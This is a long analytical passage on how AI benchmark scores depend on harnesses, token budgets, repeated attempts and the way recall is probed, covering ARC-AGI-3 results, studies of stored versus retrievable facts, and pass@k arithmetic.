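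ARC Prize had also changed the official prompt before OpenAI's experiment. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5 per cent, explains that the new prompt explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. The original prompt had mentioned only that the model's whole reply would be carried to the next turn. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because it would have cost about $40,000, so the launch scores and the later official scores were obtained with slightly different prompts.

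### Harnesses built for the games

Chollet's rule excludes tailored harnesses, which ARC Prize had tried before launch. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

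*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the grids well enough, since otherwise Opus 4.6 could not have reached 97.1 per cent. That seems right. The paper also concludes that tailored harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because success with them does not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example supports this only in part, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness carried over to one of them but not the other.

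The zero in TR87 understated what Opus 4.6 could do. The two zeros in BP35 are harder to interpret. The model may have been unable to learn that game, or both harnesses may have left out something it needed. Two low scores don't rule out a shared flaw in the harnesses, just as several chlorine tanks would all miss the same neutrinos.

Schema, a more elaborate harness built by Zeng and colleagues, makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, against 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings and 13.3 per cent with the official harness.

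Those three scores measure slightly different things. The Schema team reran any game in which Sol scored below 80 per cent, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result, whereas ARC Prize counts a single run. Schema also provides a method of investigation that Sol might not have thought of, so its designers deserve some of the credit. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

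The games in ARC Prize's competition are hidden, which removes that last problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, so a system built for the benchmark can succeed at games its makers have never seen. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize in the paper category. Their method gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness.

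It is also hard to say where tailoring begins. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a result from a toolkit that developers already use to build commercial agents. Chollet's rule would probably allow the toolkit but would exclude any added advice about the games.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI had tried in July.

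ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Semi-Private scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
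| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best scores for each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort (62.7 against 98.6 per cent) and 80 points at low effort (17.5 against 98.0 per cent).

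Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score with the Standard harness, but extra effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct it at every turn, and more effort makes the reconstruction more reliable.

Astra also did better through the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With no private reasoning, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which it can carry forward. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the private reasoning, which it then loses. This explanation is a guess, and with one run per setting it is hard to know how much of the difference is chance.

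The Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every effort level, so higher spending does not explain its higher scores. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved through both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Enforcing that limit strictly would have penalised the Standard harness more, because its costs rose faster and it made less progress.

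Press reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came through the Provider Adapter and Sol's through the Standard harness, and acknowledges that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison. Through the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

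Even so, the article's title gives the harness too much credit, because the near-perfect score depended on both a better model and a harness that kept the model's reasoning. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent, though that was on the public games. Astra scored higher than that on the Semi-Private games without those features.

### Do the two harnesses answer different questions?

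ARC Prize now reports both results and argues that neither replaces the other. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. It provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

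Astra was unusually good at keeping notes. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. Its score of 62.7 per cent accurately measures how well it can learn a game while relying on its own notes. The score is an undercount only when someone reads it as a measure of how well Astra can learn unfamiliar games.

ARC Prize introduced the benchmark as a comparison with people, though, and that makes the Standard harness harder to defend. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. Someone who forgot this after every turn and had only a few notes to go by would also play badly. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to use the same procedure for humans and AI, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that in what it lets the player remember.

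The reasoning that the Provider Adapter retains contains only what the model has already worked out from the grids it has seen. The adapter adds no hints about the game and no new tool, so in Shapere's terms it seems fairer to say that it removes interference on the path than that it improves the source. A tester who counts memory as part of the model could disagree.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that changes more by letting the model run programs in a sandbox. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers did not have those tools.

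No theory gives the Provider Adapter's sensitivity, but a third harness could hardly raise Astra's score on these games, because each game's score is capped at 100 per cent and Astra came within a fraction of a point of that. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many.

That result does not extend to every kind of learning. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize notes in explaining why it does not regard Astra as AGI. A model could master all of them and still struggle with more open-ended tasks.

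### Later models on both harnesses

ARC Prize has since tested other models both ways. Most of the later figures below come from Faisal, who reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

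The last figure is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, that score matches the Provider Adapter result, so Fable 5.2's probably does too. The list also puts GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95 per cent, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it hasn't lowered all their scores by the same proportion. Gemini 4 Argon scored about half as much through it as through the Provider Adapter, while Fable 5.2 scored more than four fifths as much. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but about 2 points behind on the Provider Adapter, though a 2-point difference between single runs means little.

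The deficit has also shrunk as models have improved. The best score on the official harness rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 81.2 per cent in December, though the new prompt may have helped a little. Homestake's deficit did not shrink in this way, because the Sun did not start producing more of the neutrinos that chlorine could capture.

The Standard harness is still useful for separating the leading models, which all score so close to 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter that the benchmark can hardly rank them. But the 20-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness may mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at learning games, and that scores near 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter leave little room for the difference to show. Or GPT-6.2 Astra may only be better at playing without its earlier reasoning. Testers could find out by running both models through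 both harnesses on games hard enough that neither model comes close to a perfect score.

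## Factual recall: answers a model stores but does not give

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a game it has never seen, while a factual question tests only whether it can produce something it met in training. A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. On an ordinary quiz, a wrong answer doesn't show which happened, just as the low count from Homestake's chlorine tank didn't show whether the Sun made few neutrinos or the neutrinos changed flavour on the way.

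Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model lacks (empty shelves) from facts it cannot reach (lost keys) by asking about the same facts in several ways.

### Ten questions about one fact

The researchers built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data. Each fact connects two things, such as a band and the club where it first played. They use Oasis and the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, as an illustration. The ten questions for that fact would look roughly like this:

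| Channel | What the model receives | Right answer | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | A passage about Oasis that stops just before the club's name | The Boardwalk | 1 |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the club | The Boardwalk | 1 |
| Direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk | 2 |
| Reverse question | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis | 2 |
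| Multiple choice | A direct or reverse question with four options | The Boardwalk or Oasis | 4 |

The researchers put every question to 13 models, eight times with thinking (reasoning written out before the answer) and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the responses, and a model passed a question if it gave more right answers than wrong ones. A second marker, based on GPT-5, agreed with 98.2 per cent of a sample of the marks, so marking errors are unlikely to matter much here.

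Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks without thinking. They call it "known" if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for five of the models:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
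| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had not encoded most of the facts.

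For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reverse questions. Such a model would complete the passage with "the Boardwalk" and name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but could not name the band that played its first gig there. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse. The same model might pick Oasis from a list of four bands, or name it after writing down what it can recall about the Manchester music scene.

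### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs one success out of two for a fact to count as encoded, and four out of four for it to count as known. The second standard is much harder to meet, so some gap would appear even if every channel worked equally well. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any question about a fact, whatever its form, and that the results are independent. Then:

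share encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

share known = 0.9⁴ = 0.66

This imaginary model has a gap of 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's, although every channel is equally hard for it. The effect is smaller in real results, which are not independent because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others. But the effect is still large enough to complicate one of the paper's main conclusions.

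Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of popular facts, which came from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 94.5 per cent of rare facts, which came from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it knew 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the model has stored rare facts but has trouble recalling them. But the imaginary model would show a similar pattern if its pass rates were 96 per cent for popular facts and 89 per cent for rare ones. It would encode nearly all of both groups, and know 85 per cent of the popular facts it encoded and 63 per cent of the rare ones.

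About half of GPT-5's gap also depends on the reverse questions. It knew about 65 per cent of the facts it encoded, but passed both direct questions for 83 per cent of them. The answer in the passage tasks is always the club, so they do not test whether the model has stored the link from the club back to the band.

A fairer comparison would use just two prompts, the direct question and the question in context. They ask for the same thing in nearly the same words, and the main difference is the passage.

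The gain from thinking is better evidence, because the questions and the pass mark are the same with and without it. GPT-5 met the pass mark on 61.8 per cent of the facts without thinking, and on 84.1 per cent when the researchers also counted facts it passed with thinking. Counting both gives borderline facts two chances to pass, which may inflate the rise a little. Thinking also adds no outside information, since the model receives no passage, options or hint.

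Thinking might still help a model work out a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that recalls that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new Manchester bands in the 1990s, then guesses the club. They argue that this is not the main explanation, because thinking recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that models had not encoded. This evidence is weaker for the strongest models, which encoded almost everything. GPT-5 failed to encode only about 100 facts, and these were probably the hardest, so thinking would be less likely to recover them in any case.

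They also considered whether thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, so that it occasionally gives the right one. The models trained to think became more consistently right, which variety alone could not achieve. When the researchers merely told the Gemma models to reason step by step, the larger ones got at least one answer right more often but became less consistent.

### Guessing from the passage

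The passage, which is typically about 100 words long and ends just before the answer, might also help a model guess. A passage about a Manchester band's early days narrows the choice of venue, and a model that knows the city's clubs could name the Boardwalk without having stored anything about the first gig. Correct guesses like this would add background counts to the reading, as cosmic rays did at Homestake.

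The researchers did not allow thinking in the passage tasks, to limit how far a model could reason from the clues. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject passages that revealed the answer, such as one that introduced the Strait of Hormuz with its Persian name when the answer was a country. Only 36 per cent of the candidate answers passed these checks. But each passage also had to point to a single answer, and the more a passage narrows the choice, the easier the answer is to guess.

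The small model Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so most passages do not give the answer away to every reader. But GPT-5 has far more related knowledge to guess with, so the Gemma result does not set an upper limit on how many facts GPT-5 could guess. Testers could measure this background of correct guesses directly by giving a model passages about events that happened after its training ended, because it could complete those correctly only by guessing.

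### Recognition and recall

People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and the multiple-choice questions test whether models do something similar. Without options, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. With options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

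Another explanation is that once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which it already handles well, and check whether it fits the question. It could pass without having stored any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

A model can also sometimes rule out an option from the wording of the question. One of the benchmark's reverse questions asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. The multiple-choice results show that the model has stored something relevant, but they are weaker evidence about what form it is stored in.

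### Reading the model's internal states

All of these channels use the text a model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also took readings from inside the model. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). The questions, about 1,700 for each model, asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician.

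They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collected about 1,000 of the model's own answers, and added the right answer if it was missing. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

K depends on how the researchers score the answers. They used three "external" scores based on the probabilities the model assigns to its output. Two measured how likely the model was to write the answer, and the third measured how likely it was to call the answer correct when asked. For the "internal" score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer to predict whether the answer is correct.

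One question asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Right? | Chance of writing it | Chance of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
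| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually have written "BMW". When asked to judge the answers, it did better but rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked every pair correctly, although it gave even the best answer a less than 50% chance of being right. It scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", but K does not depend on the size of the margin.

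Across the three models, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score (a relative increase, such as from 0.5 to 0.7). Gekhman and colleagues call this excess hidden knowledge. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked.

Llama's result shows that the measured amount of hidden knowledge depends on which external scores the researchers try. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three. Letting the models reason before judging an answer, which the researchers did not try, might have revealed some of what the probe found.

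In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with even a 0.5 per cent chance per attempt would almost certainly have appeared at least once. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Knowledge that a model stores but does not give is of little use to someone who doesn't already have the answer. The models got 21.2 per cent of questions right when they gave their single preferred answer. When the probe chose from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent only when the researchers added the missing right answers to the samples.

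### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in the model might come from those examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They removed any question that also appeared in the test, and trained mainly on questions the model already answered correctly, so that the labels would teach the probe little the model didn't know. Halving the training set hardly changed the probe's performance, which suggests that it didn't rely on memorising facts.

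The probe could still have learned general patterns. The same record label or manufacturer can be the right answer to many questions, and the researchers do not report removing answers that appeared in both training and test. A probe that learned which companies are often the right answer would do better than chance without detecting any stored fact. This is less likely for spouses, because few people are the right answer to more than one such question.

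The probe probably did not just learn to prefer what the model tends to write. If it had, an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples would rank near the bottom.

The 9 per cent is open to another doubt, because the model may represent that it is unsure of its own answers without representing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues raise this problem with earlier studies that judged answers one at a time, and they rank answers to the same question partly to avoid it. But when every sampled answer is wrong, the right answer, which the researchers added, is the only candidate the model did not write. It could come first just because the probe gives low scores to everything the model wrote. The researchers could test this by adding a wrong answer that the model had also never written and counting how often it came first. Testing the probe on a model with deliberately planted facts would calibrate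 it more directly.

### The first token as a cue

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for where recall fails. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a wrong first token can commit the model to a wrong answer. The researchers started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue.

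They tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of English quiz questions. Their main results leave out single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. For longer answers, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors, depending on the model, and over 40 per cent in 13 of the 16. It also made some right answers wrong, but in every model it corrected more than three answers for each one it spoiled.

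The cue obviously gives something away. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. They ran several controls:

- A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 points on average.
- The model's own most likely wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models they checked.
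- A neutral opening, which introduced an answer without hinting at it, changed accuracy by less than one point in Llama 3.1 8B.

These controls show that the cue works because of its content, but not that the model had stored the answer, since only the right token carries information about that answer.

The researchers therefore checked whether the most revealing cues helped most. They compared the cue with a method that tries each of the model's own likely first tokens and counts a success if any of them leads to the right answer. When the right token was not on the model's list, the cue beat this method by about 8 points if only one answer in the data began with that token, and by 10 to 16 points if 2 to 20 answers did. If the cue worked only by giving the answer away, its advantage should have been larger when only one answer began with the token. This is a rough measure of how much a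 cue reveals, because a token that begins only one answer in the data may begin many other names.

### Swapping the cues

The most informative control paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities, and tried the first token of each answer on both questions. If the answers were Paris and London, the model would continue from the start of "Paris" and from the start of "London" on each question. Each token was therefore the right cue once and the wrong cue once, which cancels out any tendency of a particular token to produce confident text. The researchers used only questions where the right token was outside the model's list of likely first tokens, and reported results for those where the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability.

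The right and wrong cues changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about equally often (74 and 78 per cent), so following a cue does not show that a model recognises the answer. But the four models tested this way continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of questions. That figure would be 50 per cent if the cue conveyed only the type of answer.

This is clear evidence of recognition, but only for a minority of these questions. If a model always favoured the right start when it had stored the answer and otherwise chose at random, favouring the right start 60 per cent of the time would mean that it had stored the answers to a fifth of the questions, and 67 per cent would mean about a third.

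Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with thinking. With thinking, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues tested whether a fact was stored by using the passage tasks, without thinking, and requiring a majority of right answers. Sok and colleagues treat one success in 16 as that test, but a single success could be a lucky guess, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems.

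A model can rarely find the right first character without the answer key. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B begin an answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits. For 64 per cent of questions, at least one of the 36 resulting answers was right, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 per cent. When its original answer had begun with the wrong character, the model was more confident in that start than in the right one about 60 per cent of the time.

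## Token budgets and repeated attempts: a score that keeps moving

The tests of factual recall gave models 16 or 1,000 attempts at a question, but many published benchmark scores come from a single attempt with a fixed token budget. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through repairing a program scores zero, the same as a model that could not start the repair. More tokens or more attempts can distinguish these cases, though extra attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck.

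### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far scores rise with the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran five benchmarks on three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They also used AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 hacking exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

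In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of every task. It could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The models also used compaction on long runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
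|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

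All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it couldn't get any further, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve problems. The Terminal-Bench gain is small partly because they measured it from the number of tokens models use in 3.3 hours. That is the benchmark's longest time limit. The shortest is 10 minutes, and half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

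The threshold for "still improving" is also low. A model only has to gain more than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. On Terminal-Bench, where each model made 860 runs, three late successes would be enough. A run counted as a success from its first right answer, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so these curves can level off but never fall. Scores on most of the benchmarks were lower when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback.

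### Why scores rise with the budget

On AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds three points to a score, so does going from 16 million to 32 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

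Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, trace this smooth line to the individual tasks. Each task has a fairly narrow range of budgets over which success goes from unlikely to likely, and a benchmark combines many tasks with different ranges. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the designers chose. Scores on a benchmark of long tasks can keep rising at budgets where scores on a benchmark of short tasks have levelled off.

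The number of tokens a task needs rises fairly regularly with its length. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that returns diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. The logarithmic line also shows diminishing returns, and HealthBench scores did level off. But MIRI's trend line joins the average scores of the ten best models at each level of token use. Because it compares different models, it can't show whether any one of them would have improved with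 more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. A limit that barely lowered an older model's score may therefore hide much of what its successor can do.

### Less labour than the people they were compared with

Some benchmarks that compare models with people give the models far fewer resources. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post on the joelbkr blog by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gives several examples. In PaperBench, models try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best model, but they had four times as long, and their score was the best of three attempts. WeirdML's tasks would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds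 of dollars in labour, while each model run costs at most a few dollars.

PostTrainBench gives a model ten hours on one graphics processor to improve another language model, but some models stop on their own after two to four. A tester who makes them continue may be removing an obstacle, or may be supplying judgement the models lack about when to stop.

The post predicts that recent models would do much better on these benchmarks with more labour, but it reports no new runs. It has firmer evidence from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. METR's researchers expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising. The score from a single long attempt usually did level off, so the rise came from making many short attempts and keeping the best. Keeping the best is fair on RE-Bench because most of its tasks show the model a running score, which it can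 use to pick the best attempt itself.

The post calls a model's labour "adequate" if the model can spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. The cost rule sets a stopping point even if performance never stops improving. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that spend more because they take on larger tasks from models that spend more relative to the human cost of the same task. A large token budget may still be small compared with a person's wage. AISI's hacking runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average.

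### At least one success in k attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model writes a working program one time in twenty. With 20 attempts, its chance of writing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Someone with a thorough set of tests can pick out the working program, so a score from a single attempt undercounts what the model can usefully do.

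Suppose a model guesses at random among four options. With eight attempts, its chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90 per cent. The calculation is the same, but the result is an overcount, because a person who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which guess to keep. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. If those questions had stayed in, a model could have found the answer in the runs with feedback by submitting each option in turn.

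Even though that exam had no options to choose from, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points when it didn't. Some of the larger gain is useful persistence, but that gain relies on information from the answer key. A programmer can get similar information by running tests, but a doctor treating a difficult case often can't.

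The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it requires the model's chance of success on each task, not just its average score. If a model scores 5 per cent on a single attempt because it has a 5 per cent chance on every task, 20 attempts raise its score to 64 per cent. If it scores 5 per cent because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 20 attempts leave its score unchanged.

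Testers can estimate the effect of repeated attempts by running each task n times and counting the c successes. The chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in ten runs, pass@5 is 0.5. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, stresses that the runs must be independent. Successive submissions within one run are not independent, because the model can see what it has already tried.

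Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Beyond Pass@k*, show that a high score may mean little when a model gets many attempts. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 100 per cent on a set of probability problems when given 8,192 attempts at each. The whole set had only 30 different answers, and picking from them at random would give a 97 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 100 attempts.

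One proposal is to count the tasks that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, one model solved 15 per cent of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1 per cent in at least four fifths. Both figures are useful, because the first shows what the model can sometimes do and the second shows what a user could rely on.

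Extra attempts also give a scorer more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the scorer accepts a wrong answer with probability q, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − q)^k. McFadyen and colleagues checked this for Humanity's Last Exam, where the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. Over ten attempts, that error rate would inflate the score by at most about half a percentage point.

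Their HealthBench result is less secure. Splitting the 10 million tokens among ten runs, and counting a success if any run scored above the median, raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. But the best of ten runs tends to be one that the marker scored too high. They argue that the marker's errors cancel out because it marks too high about as often as too low, which is true of an average but not of the best run. About 17 per cent of the marks they checked were more than 0.2 too high on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. If such errors were independent, ten answers would include at least one 84 per cent of the time. The errors cluster on certain questions, which lowers that figure, but some of the gain may still be marking error.

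### Twenty-one models and a perfect judge

The full title of *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) states that benchmarks miss 82 per cent of model performance. The researchers ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and compared several ways of choosing an answer:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
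| Best model for each question, one answer | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from each model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from each model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82 per cent is the average cut in errors across 16 benchmarks, and the average gain in accuracy is about 13 points. Each benchmark counts equally, however few errors there were to remove. Going from 97.4 to 100 per cent on a set of Python exercises counts as a 100 per cent cut, while going from 40.8 to 74.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench counts as a 56 per cent cut. If the scores are averaged first, errors fall from 17.6 to 4.8 per cent, a cut of 73 per cent.

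The "perfect judge" knows which answers are right and costs nothing. With ten answers from each model, a question counts as solved if any of 210 answers is right. This is the same formula with a factor for each model:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − p₂₁)^k

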